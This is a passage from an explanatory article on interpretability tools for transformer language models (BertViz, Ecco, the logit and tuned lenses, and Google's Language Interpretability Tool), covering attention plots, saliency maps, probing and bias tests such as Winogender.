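Single components are also less reliable to interpret. Rotating all the queries and keys in the example by 45 degrees leaves both dot products, and so both weights, unchanged. But the component-by-component products become (−1, 3) and (1, 3), so the difference between the weights now comes from the first component. The queries and keys of a head in BERT or GPT-2 could be rotated the same way without changing its behaviour, so a component that looks important in the neuron view may have no meaning of its own.

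According to the *BertViz* documentation, the neuron view works only with three modified models that come with the tool, because it needs queries and keys that the standard software doesn't return. The other two views work with most models in the Hugging Face library, although long inputs and large models slow them down.

### Pronouns, sentence pairs and distance

Vig demonstrated each view with an example. For the attention-head view, Vig gave GPT-2 small two prompts: "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" and the same words ending in "He". The model continued the first as if "She" were the nurse and the second as if "He" were the doctor. In one head that seemed to match pronouns to people, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", and "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig concluded that how the model resolves pronouns may encode gender bias.

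The plot identifies a head worth investigating, but two prompts can't show that the head caused the continuations. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) returned to gender bias with a method that can test causes. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. After "The man said that", "she" fell to 2.4% and "he" rose to 31.5%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" rose from about 0.14 to 13.1.

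To find which parts of the model produced the difference, the team kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave one component, such as an attention head, the value it would have had with "man". The resulting change in the ratio measures how much of the effect passes through that component. Much of the effect passed through relatively few components. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) later used three similar methods to search all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Heads are a good place to look because, as the paper explains, a head has to bring the information about gender from an earlier word unless the last word of the prompt carries it.

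Vig's use case for the model view was paraphrase detection, in which BERT predicts whether two sentences mean the same thing. Heads that connect the sentences are a natural place to look for the words that BERT treats as matching. Their cross-hatched lines make them quick to find in the grid, and Vig picked out head 0 in layer 3. The use case did not test whether BERT relies on these connections for its prediction.

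Vig demonstrated the neuron view on a GPT-2 head whose attention fades gradually with the distance between tokens. All tokens except the first had very similar queries, so the pattern seemed to depend little on the text's content. A few components produced most of the fading because their query-key products fell steadily with distance. The neuron view thus explains a pattern that the other views can only display, and Vig suggested editing those components to change how far back the head attends.

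It is less clear that such a change would affect what the model can do. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) averaged attention over all the heads in several models and found that it fell steeply with distance, then leveled off. In GPT-2, tokens 50 positions back received about 90% less attention than tokens 5 positions back. But the rate of decline did not predict how well a model could retrieve a name from earlier in the text.

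### Whether attention explains predictions

Attention weights look like importance scores because they are positive, add up to 1 and correspond to readable words, and many researchers treated them that way. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on models simpler than transformers. An LSTM processed the text in both directions, and a single attention layer combined its outputs into a prediction. They argued that if the weights explained the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and moving attention to different words should change the prediction.

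Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, the ranking of words by attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with their ranking by gradient, and about 0.30 with their ranking by how much the prediction changed when each word was removed. Jain and Wallace then held the rest of the model fixed and searched for very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative review, the model's own weights emphasized "waste" and the replacement weights emphasized "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. Randomly shuffling the weights in that review typically changed the output by only 0.006.

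They suspected that the LSTM was responsible. Its output at the word "waste" can carry information from the whole review, so a weight there can reflect more than that word. In a model that processed each word separately, the weights' correlation with gradients was about 0.65. Medical records were a partial exception to the other finding. Changing the weights did alter the prediction for patients with diabetes, perhaps because a few words in those records are decisive.

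Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the replacement weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text. An average film review has 179 tokens, and the new weights only had to reproduce one number, so Jain and Wallace could be expected to find some that worked. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can explain a prediction without being the only possible explanation.

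Their replacement test was harder to pass. They trained a whole second model to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. On film reviews, one such model had clearly different attention and an F1 score of 0.906 (1 is perfect), compared with the original's 0.902. The difference in attention was still smaller than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested.

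Wiegreffe and Pinter then checked whether the alternative weights contained the same information about the words. They gave fixed weights to a simple classifier that could not see any word's neighbours, and compared its F1 scores on four tasks:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review excerpts | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
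| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the classifier more than the weights it learned itself, so they do contain general information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. Anaemia was the exception, possibly because its alternative weights had stayed closer to the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that some of the earlier tasks were poor tests. On news articles, forcing equal weights on the LSTM model lowered its score only from 0.964 to 0.960, and changing the weights should have little effect if a model barely needs attention.

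The two papers' findings are closer than their titles suggest. Both found that a model can reach the same prediction with different attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter warned researchers against treating the weights as the only correct explanation of a decision. The papers disagreed mainly about what an explanation has to do. A faithful explanation identifies what the model used, while a plausible one only has to make sense to a person. Attention can provide a plausible explanation that isn't faithful, and finding the cause of a biased continuation requires a faithful one.

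*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that this debate mostly concerned LSTM classifiers with one attention mechanism, so the numerical results do not transfer directly to BERT or GPT-2. Jain and Wallace's worry about mixed information does apply to these models, probably more strongly, because by the time a late layer attends to "nurse", earlier layers have already added information from other words to the vector at that position.

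The debate remains unresolved. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defended attention by transforming the weights into what it called efficient attention. Contrary to earlier results, replacing one set of these transformed weights with another did change a model's predictions. This supports efficient attention more than the raw weights that BertViz draws.

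Dangal and Shakya argued the opposite, using language models that generate text. They added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation, which raised the attention these tokens received by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not change measurably in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models. The larger Llama model showed early signs of harm, and in a fourth model the gains and losses cancelled out. They concluded that average attention describes a model's behaviour but does not drive it. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back but looked for its effects much further away. They also gave every head the same bonus, so it remains unclear whether the weights of a particular head matter.

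### Reading an attention plot

A plot reliably shows where a head's weights fall on a given input. Weights from many sentences can show what patterns the head tends to follow. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes studies that found BERT heads that follow particular grammatical relations or attend to words a fixed distance away. It also describes findings that GPT-2's attention matches sentence structure best in the middle layers.

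A line in BertViz can be strong without being important. In an earlier version of the BertViz paper, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), Vig noticed that many GPT-2 heads put all their attention on the first token. Vig interpreted this as a null pattern, which a head produces when the text contains nothing it responds to, and suggested giving models a separate null position to make the plots easier to read. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), by Vig and Yonatan Belinkov, filtered out this attention before measuring how much a head's pattern varied with the text.

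Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Meta's Llama 405B went to the marker that begins the text. They also examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to this marker. The marker had the smallest value vector, so attending to it left the other tokens almost unchanged. On a plot, the head's strongest lines would therefore appear when it had the least effect on those tokens.

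Sinks can still be useful. When Barbero and colleagues removed the marker, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the vectors of the other tokens much more. They argue that sinks keep a deep model from mixing its tokens together too much. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites recent evidence that the sink carries information about the whole input, which is a reason not to simply ignore it. Giving a model a null position, much as Vig proposed, has only partly worked. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a learned sink took over most of this attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the feature out of their final model.

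Removing heads gives a more direct measure of their importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews early experiments that did this, in which heads with high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important. Heads that attended to rare words had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs. Other methods correct the weights. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), tracing attention through all the layers matches the results of removing parts of the input or model more closely than using the raw weights does, and combining attention with gradients generally works better than using attention alone.

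Attention remains useful for finding patterns that such experiments can test. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) asked ten models whether a user held a false belief that the user had just stated. All ten attended more to the false claim on questions they got wrong, and in nine the difference was statistically significant, even after allowing for the claim's length. This is a correlation, so the extra attention may not have caused the errors. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) used attention patterns to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, then switched off the most informative heads and compared the effect with switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

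The BertViz documentation now warns that attention may not directly explain a prediction. For users who want to know how the input affected the output, it recommends the saliency methods in Ecco and in the Language Interpretability Tool, which also displays attention.

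## Grouping neurons and reading intermediate layers: Ecco

Ecco is a Python library that Jay Alammar released in late 2020. It wraps a language model from the Hugging Face library, records its internal values as it reads or generates text, and draws interactive figures in a coding notebook, so users can study their own sentences. The first versions supported GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT). Ecco's repository described it as an alpha release of a research project.

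*Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) emphasizes feed-forward neurons, which earlier work on transformers had explored less than attention. Their sublayer often holds about two-thirds of a block's parameters. In GPT-2, if each token's vector has *d* numbers, the attention sublayer needs four *d* × *d* tables of weights, for queries, keys, values and combining the heads' outputs. The feed-forward sublayer expands the vector to 4*d* neurons and then shrinks it back to *d*, which takes two tables of 4*d*² weights each. It therefore holds 8*d*² of the block's 12*d*² weights.

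### Saliency for generated text

Ecco makes a separate saliency map for every token a language model generates, because the model generates one token at a time and adds each to its input. A saliency map for a classifier, by comparison, explains one output. When the user hovers over a generated token, Ecco shades the earlier tokens by their importance to it.

The calculation resembles the activation-times-gradient method of the building-blocks interfaces, but it applies to the input. Let *X*ᵢ be the embedding of token *i*, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model, and let *f* be the score of the generated token before softmax. The importance of token *i* is

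‖(∂*f*/∂*X*ᵢ) ⊙ *X*ᵢ‖,

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors component by component and the bars give the length of the result. Ecco divides each length by their total to get percentages.

Taking the length discards the sign. If a token's embedding is (2, 1) and its gradient is (0.5, −1), the products are 1 and −1. They sum to 0, so the linear approximation predicts no net effect, but the vector (1, −1) has a length of about 1.41. A high percentage therefore shows that the score is sensitive to a token, but doesn't show that the token made the output more likely. Alammar chose this method because it had performed well in an earlier comparison on text classification, but that result is weaker support for using it on generated text.

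In *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models* (2020), Alammar gave GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the prompt "William Shakespeare was born in the year". It correctly produced 1564 as two tokens, "15" and "64", while smaller GPT-2 models got the year wrong. For "15", the name received 53% of the importance (20% for "William" and 33% for "Shakespeare"), "year" 22% and "born" 14%. For "64", the name received 60%, and the next most important token was the generated "15".

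In a less straightforward example, Alammar asked DistilGPT-2, a small model with six layers, to continue a numbered list of European Union countries that began with Austria, Belgium and Bulgaria. When it generated "Denmark", those three names received about 45% of the importance and "European Union" about 8%. Alammar acknowledged choosing an output with only European countries, since other runs included China and Mexico. The percentages and the errors are both consistent with the model continuing a list of countries more than recalling the EU's members. A user could test this by changing the three names and keeping the heading.

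### Neuron groups in a counting sequence

DistilGPT-2 has 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each of its six layers, or 18,432 in total. Alammar gave it the text "1, 2, 3", which it continued by counting upwards, and plotted some of the activations from one layer. Most were zero or close to it, and the plot was hard to interpret. Clustering the neurons helped, but the result was still noisy. Alammar then followed the suggestion in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and applied non-negative matrix factorization, using tokens in place of positions in a photograph. An earlier attempt with principal component analysis, which allows negative values, had produced groups that were harder to interpret.

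When Ecco grouped the neurons into two factors, one was most active when the model produced a number and the other when it produced a comma. The number factor drew on 5,449 neurons and the comma factor on 8,542, and they shared 4,365. About 80% of the neurons in the number factor also belonged to the comma factor, so calling them "number neurons" would be wrong. The factors differ more in how they weight neurons than in which neurons they contain.

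It is also unclear from this sequence what the factors respond to. Numbers and commas alternate, so the model always produces a number right after reading a comma. A neuron that detects commas would therefore be active at the same moments as one that helps produce the next number. Ecco colours input tokens by the activations that followed reading them and output tokens by the activations that produced them, but in this sequence the colouring can't distinguish the two kinds of neuron. A text in which commas sometimes precede words could help distinguish them.

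The user chooses how many factors to use, and changing this changes the groups. With five factors, the factor for numbers split into three, one each for the start, middle and end of the sequence. Another factor was active only on the first token, a pattern that Alammar found in several GPT-2 examples.

Ten factors from the first layer, computed on a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, included ones for pronouns, auxiliary verbs, linking verbs and commas. With eighteen factors, Alammar also found some for adverbs and fragments of words, and larger numbers gave factors for single words, such as "nothing" and "man". Several of the ten factors followed position in the text instead of grammar. The first layer receives information about position, but Alammar left open whether the neurons respond to it directly or to something that attention has already computed.

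Like the groups in the building-blocks interfaces, these factors are specific to a single input. The pronoun factor shows that some neurons were active together on this passage's pronouns, but they may not form a group on other texts.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Ecco's third main display shows how the ranking of possible next tokens changes from layer to layer. It uses the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A logit is a token's score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

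Each block adds an update to the token's running vector. After the last block, the model normalizes this vector and multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same final step to the vector *h* from an earlier layer:

scores = normalize(*h*) × *W*.

Decoding an intermediate layer's hidden state directly into token scores is equivalent to setting all the remaining layers' updates to zero. In GPT-2 XL, this turns a vector of 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores. For example, after the fragment "an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" in some earlier layers and became "oregressive" only later, completing the correct word, "autoregressive".

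The method could easily have failed, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the final step then couldn't decode vectors from earlier layers. According to nostalgebraist, GPT-2 probably avoids such rotations because each block only adds to the vector, and because training penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

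Ecco can show the rank that each layer gives to the token the model finally produced. In the counting sequence, the commas reached the top rank in earlier layers than the numbers did. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar pattern in larger models, where punctuation and function words appeared in earlier layers than nouns and verbs.

The display can also compare chosen tokens. Alammar compared "is" with "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet" in DistilGPT-2. The first five layers ranked "is" higher, and only the last ranked "are" higher. Alammar asked why five layers would fail, but the result has several possible explanations. The nearby singular noun "cabinet" may have influenced the early layers, or the plural of "keys" may not yet have reached the last position. The plural could also be there already in a form that the final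 step does not decode. Or "is" may have ranked higher because it is more common.

Gupta and colleagues found evidence for such a default. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with 33% in the final layer. Almost 80% of those early predictions later changed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a small experiment by a self-described beginner, found that part of the final step in GPT-2 small adds a fixed bonus that tends to be larger for common tokens. With the bonus removed, the model's eventual prediction had a median rank of 910 in the first layer, instead of 43.

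A user could narrow down the explanations with two more prompts. If the early layers also rank "is" above "are" after "The keys", the word "cabinet" can't be the reason. If they rank "are" above "is" after "The key to the cabinets", the reason is probably the nearest noun.

### Where the logit lens misreads a layer

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) found that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but often fails on other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read, not a plausible next one. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some tokens over others. Its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia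 model.

The main cause is that a model's way of representing information changes gradually from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a translation for each layer, which replaces *h* with *Ah* + *b* before the final step. Training chooses the matrix *A* and the vector *b* to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The translated predictions were more accurate and much less biased than the untranslated ones.

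A lens that matches the final prediction can hide the steps before it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared the lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the logit lens showed both in order in the later layers, but only fragments of words before that. The tuned lens skipped "Mars" and showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. In the earliest layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage came from the vector *b*, which is the same for every input. Some of the common tokens Gupta and colleagues saw may therefore have come from the tuned lens they used, although they ran checks intended to rule this out.

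Gurnee and colleagues proposed another correction, the Jacobian lens, which averages over many texts how a small change in a layer's vector would affect current and later outputs. With it, they found more of the known intermediate steps than with either alternative on all six sets of prompts. In the GPT-2 experiment, the plain logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at almost every layer. But the main test there was predicting the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues had also found the Jacobian lens to be the worst of the three at that. The best lens therefore depends on whether the user wants the model's likely answer or the steps towards it. None of the lenses shows by itself what the model uses, because later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highly in the middle of the model, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out.

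### Probing BERT for parts of speech

Besides displaying single examples with Ecco, Alammar used it to test whether BERT's feed-forward neurons contain information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Alammar took 10,000 tokens of labelled English text and recorded each layer's feed-forward activations and hidden states, which are the running vectors that each block passes on. Alammar then trained a simple classifier, or probe, on 67% of the tokens to predict the part of speech from one of these two sets of values, and tested it on the rest.

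High accuracy alone is weak evidence, because a probe can memorize that "dog" is a noun without finding any grammatical information in the model. The study therefore trained a second probe on a control task, in which each word has a random part of speech, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's. On BERT's initial embeddings, accuracy was 87.6% but selectivity was only 6.1 points, so a probe could learn meaningless labels almost as well as real ones.

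The feed-forward activations were roughly as informative as the hidden states overall, but the two diverged in layers 2 and 3, counting from 0:

| Layer | Feed-forward accuracy (%) | Feed-forward selectivity (points) | Hidden-state accuracy (%) | Hidden-state selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3 | 14.8 | 93.6 | 17.9 |
| 2 | 87.3 | 35.9 | 94.2 | 20.9 |
| 3 | 84.7 | 34.6 | 94.7 | 23.9 |
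| 4 | 94.2 | 18.9 | 94.9 | 27.5 |

Alammar suggested that different feed-forward layers might store different subsets of the information, which the model then assembles in its hidden states, but the drop in accuracy does not establish this. The control probe's score, which is accuracy minus selectivity, fell from 78.5% in layer 1 to 51.4% in layer 2, while accuracy on real parts of speech fell by only 6 points. Layer 2's activations were therefore much worse for memorizing words but only slightly worse for grammar. The hidden states could keep improving regardless, because each block adds to what earlier blocks have stored.

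### From pictures to testable hypotheses

Alammar advises users to use visualizations to build intuitions and then to form hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. This advice comes from *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), which argues that a striking picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to keep using intuition, but also to measure more, compare results with a baseline, and run experiments with the people the explanations are for. In one study they cite, saliency maps did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about images, and in another the maps helped only slightly.

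They also showed how to strengthen a hypothesis. Finding neurons that respond to a feature is weak evidence that the network needs them. A better hypothesis predicts that switching them off will harm performance. A strong one predicts on which examples performance will drop, and compares single neurons with patterns spread over many neurons.

For the counting sequence, a user could predict that switching off the 1,084 neurons that belong only to the number factor would disrupt the numbers but not the commas, and that switching off 1,084 random neurons would not have this effect. A user could get the idea for this experiment from Ecco but could not run it there, because none of the six displays listed in Ecco's documentation changes activations.

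Such a test can overturn a convincing label. Leavitt and Morcos describe a network with a "sentiment neuron" that seemed to track whether a review was positive or negative, yet removing it hardly affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. But removal can also mislead, because other neurons may carry the same information. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that intervening on a model comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, but that a properly falsifiable claim also needs a stable unit to intervene on and predictable effects. Ecco's factors are not yet stable units, because they change with the passage and the number of factors the user chooses.

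## Linking examples, edits and metrics: the Language Interpretability Tool

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), which Google released in 2020, builds in some of the testing that Ecco leaves to its users. In *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020), Tenney, Wexler and colleagues present it as a way to find out when a model performs poorly, why it made a particular prediction, and what happens when someone changes the input in a controlled way.

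LIT starts from a dataset, usually labelled test examples, and the model's predictions on it, whereas Ecco and BertViz start from a single text. Three of LIT's ten original panels draw on the model's internals: an attention plot, a map of activation vectors and a panel of saliency maps. The others mostly show examples, predictions and scores.

### Two forerunners

Google's earlier What-If Tool did not display a model's internals. Doing so would have required users to write code for each model, which participants in usability studies generally disliked. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the tool on models that predict from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. A user could change one person's capital gains, rerun the model and see whether the prediction changed. The tool could also find the most similar person who received the opposite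 prediction, and compare accuracy across groups defined by several attributes at once.

*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) explained single predictions of language models with saliency maps and two automatic tests. One test, HotFlip, uses gradients to choose word substitutions that change a prediction. The other, input reduction, removes as many words as it can without changing the prediction. For one sentence, the words "in downtown" were enough for a model to label a name as a location. The toolkit could compute gradients for many kinds of model, but only those built with the AllenNLP library.

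LIT combines the What-If Tool's editing and group comparisons with explanations of this kind. Tenney and colleagues wanted to save researchers from switching between tools or adapting research code, which could take days.

### How the panels work together

A selection in one panel updates the others. If a user selects an isolated cluster in the map of activation vectors, the metrics table shows the model's accuracy on those examples alone. The user can also click a cell in the confusion matrix, a table that counts predicted labels against true ones, to select all the negative reviews that the model classified as positive. The user can then open one review, look at its saliency map, and search the dataset for others with the same wording.

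The browser keeps one shared record of the current model, dataset and selection, and every panel reads from it, so a developer can add a panel without connecting it to the others. The map of activation vectors has the same distortions as the projections behind activation atlases, but here the user can check an apparent cluster against the examples and their scores.

The user can also edit an example and run the model on the new version. *Components and Features*, documentation from PAIR, one of the Google teams behind LIT, describes a button that adds the edited example to the dataset and shows its predictions next to those for the original. LIT records which original each edit came from. It can also generate edits automatically, for instance by replacing "great" with "terrible" throughout the dataset, or by translating sentences into another language and back to produce paraphrases.

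### Describing a model with a spec

LIT supports models with different inputs and outputs through a spec, a short description in which the developer lists each field and its type. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the input spec lists two text fields, the premise and the hypothesis. The output spec lists a set of class probabilities and names the dataset field that holds the correct label. LIT's metrics code uses the spec to find the probabilities and the correct labels, then calculates accuracy, so the developer doesn't have to write instructions for the metrics panel.

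A developer can begin with a model that returns only predictions and add further outputs later, as PAIR's *LIT Python API* explains. More displays become available as the model returns more:

| What the model provides | What LIT can add |
|---|---|
| Class probabilities | Metrics, a confusion matrix and LIME saliency maps |
| One activation vector per example | A map of the dataset |
| Tokens and their gradients | Saliency maps based on the size of the gradient |
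| Token embeddings as well | Saliency maps that multiply gradients by embeddings |
| The ability to accept altered embeddings | Integrated gradients, which sum gradients along a path from a baseline input |
| Attention weights | An attention plot |

LIME doesn't need access to a model's internals because it removes or masks words many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. This makes it slow, and it can be noisy on long inputs.

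The spec makes LIT compatible with any model that runs from Python, but gives it only shallow access to the model's internals. LIT does not compute gradients itself, so the developer's code has to return them. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged that methods such as integrated gradients, which have to manipulate parts of the model directly, need more code in LIT than in AllenNLP Interpret. For some models, developers can now use a wrapper in the TransformerLens library's *transformer_lens.lit* package, which passes attention weights, activation vectors from each layer and token gradients to LIT.

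A later addition, TCAV, uses a selection of examples to investigate a model's internals. In PAIR's demonstration, the user selects film reviews that mention acting. LIT trains a linear classifier to separate their activation vectors from those of other reviews, which gives a direction for "acting" in activation space. It then calculates how often a small move in that direction would raise the score for a positive review. The result was about nine times in ten. Any selection of reviews produces a direction, so LIT repeats the procedure with random selections and warns the user if the difference in results is not statistically significant.

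### Testing a classifier on "not"

Tenney and colleagues first used LIT to test how well a BERT model that classifies film reviews handles negation. They searched the test data for "not" and found 56 sentences, all of which the model had classified correctly.

This result is limited evidence that the model handles negation. A model that misclassified 5% of such sentences would still have about a 6% chance of getting all 56 right. A sentence that contains "not" may also be negative for other reasons, so the model could classify it correctly without using that word.

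The team examined one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." Saliency maps suggested that "not" and "ultimate" mattered most. Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and keeping "not" but replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive.

Two invented models show why the second edit is more informative. Both score "ultimate" as 2 and "worst" as −2. Model A treats "not" as a negative word and subtracts 3. Model B treats it as a negation and multiplies the score by −½.

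| Wording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ultimate | 2 | 2 |
| not the ultimate | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 × −½ = −1 |
| not the worst | −2 − 3 = −5 | −2 × −½ = 1 |

The models agree on the original review and on the version without "not". A heatmap that shows only how strongly each word affects the score would highlight both words in either model. The models differ only after the change to "worst", and the BERT model responded like model B.

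Editing a word can establish whether it affects the prediction, because the model processes the new sentence. A gradient-based heatmap only estimates the effect of small changes, and it scores each word separately even when the words work in combination. A heatmap is therefore often most useful for choosing what to edit. *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* (Wexler and Tenney, 2020) shows a misclassified review in which "laughable" seemed to raise the positive score. Replacing that word would show whether it did.

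The gangster-film edits cover only one sentence. To find out whether the model generally handles "not" this way, a user would have to make similar edits to many sentences and check the results together.

### Pronouns and occupations

The second case applies one kind of edit across a whole dataset. Coreference models predict whom a pronoun refers to. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced 720 sentences, called Winogender schemas, to test whether the pronoun's gender affects that prediction. The sentences cover 60 occupations. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" is the paramedic. Its partner ends with "she was already dead", so "she" is the passenger. Each sentence also has versions with "he" and "they". Majority votes among crowdworkers matched the intended answer for 718 of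 the 720 sentences, so people rarely found them ambiguous.

Tenney and colleagues loaded these sentences and a coreference model into LIT. They used a plot to select occupations in which fewer than 25% of US workers are women, then split the results by pronoun and correct answer. When the correct answer was the occupation, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5% of the time.

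Because the male and female versions of a sentence differ only in the pronoun, the gap shows that the model uses gender where it should not. The gap does not by itself show that the model associates these occupations with men, because a model that was less likely to link female pronouns to any occupation would also produce one. Rudinger and colleagues had found a slight general tendency like this in a neural system, which linked 87% of male pronouns and 80% of female pronouns to the occupation. A LIT user could check by selecting occupations in which most workers are women. If the gap reversed there, stereotypes about occupations would be the better explanation.

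Rudinger and colleagues warned that their sentences can reveal bias in a model but cannot rule it out. A model may pass all 720 and still use gender wrongly in other kinds of sentence.

### Edits that change too much

An edit isolates a cause only if nothing else relevant changes. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found in *WinoPron* that Winogender does not always meet this condition. In 17% of the templates, switching to "they" also changes the verb, as when "he was" becomes "they were", so a lower score for "they" could come partly from the verb. Some pairs of sentences also differ in more than their endings. In one pair, a counsellor discloses something to a patient in one sentence and the patient discloses something to the counsellor in the other, so the order of the two people changes along with the correct answer.

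Nine systems scored an average of 10 points lower on the corrected and enlarged dataset. The faults explain only part of this drop, because the new dataset also has many more pronouns in object position, such as "him", which all the systems found harder. LIT's comparison of male and female pronouns mostly avoids these problems, since "he was" becomes "she was" and the people stay in the same order.

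Automatic edits carry more risk. Paraphrasing a sentence by translating it into another language and back may change several words at once, so the user cannot tell which word changed the prediction. HotFlip can produce sentences that nobody would write. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" in a story review containing "would recommend it to anyone" changes the prediction from positive to negative. The model is clearly sensitive to the word, but its response to a broken sentence may be a poor guide to how it classifies ordinary reviews.

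An edit can also change the correct label. If a user changes "great" to "terrible" in a film review, the example needs a new label, or the metrics table will count a correct prediction as an error. LIT lets users correct labels before adding generated examples to the dataset.

### Tracing a summary to its training data

In the third case, Tenney and colleagues looked for the source of an error in a news summary by T5, a Google text-generation model. They plotted the quality score of each summary and picked one with a middling score. In it, the cricketer Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain". The model had given "by" a probability of 28.7% at that point.

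LIT then searched the training data for the examples whose vectors in the model were closest to those of the faulty summary. In the 25 examples it retrieved, "captain" appeared 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. The team concluded that the training data had strongly biased the model towards the erroneous phrase.

The evidence for this is weaker than in the other two cases. The search selects examples because they resemble the summary, so many would probably mention captains whether or not they caused the error. The team did not report how often the same words appear in other sports articles. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without these examples and see whether the phrase disappeared. However, LIT works with trained models and has no tools for monitoring or repeating training.

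### From datasets to prompts

The original interface could handle about 10,000 examples. LIT's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that LIT needs predictions for the whole dataset when the page loads, and that the browser draws the map of activation vectors. A 2022 version raised the limit to 100,000, according to PAIR's *Releases*, and changed "Language" in the tool's name to "Learning" because the tool now also supported images and tables.

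By 2024, many developers were writing prompts for large language models instead of training classifiers, so they often needed to debug a single long input. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) added a panel for debugging these prompts. The user selects part of the model's response, and the panel shades the earlier text by its estimated influence on that part. The user can also enter a different response to see which parts of the prompt would favour it.

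The panel offers two measures for each token. One is the length of the gradient, and the other multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding and adds up the products. The token in the Ecco example had a gradient of (0.5, −1) and products that cancelled out, so it scores about 1.12 on the first measure and 0 on the second. A prompt may contain thousands of tokens, so the panel can add up the scores over words, sentences or paragraphs.

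Adding up token scores can favour long passages. Twenty tokens that score 0.02 each total 0.4, more than a single word that scores 0.3. Tenney and colleagues recognized that long segments might look too important, but reported that in informal use the important ones were still easy to find.

In the main example, a developer has written a prompt that gets a model to recommend dishes. The model suggests quiche to someone who cannot eat eggs, although its own analysis mentions the eggs. The heatmap highlights a line from one of the worked examples in the prompt, which notes that onion soup contains onions the customer dislikes. The next line recommends the soup anyway, probably because of a copying mistake. The heatmap leads the developer to the right example, but the highlighted line is correct, so the developer has to read on to find the mistake. The developer could then test the diagnosis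 by correcting the example and rerunning the prompt.

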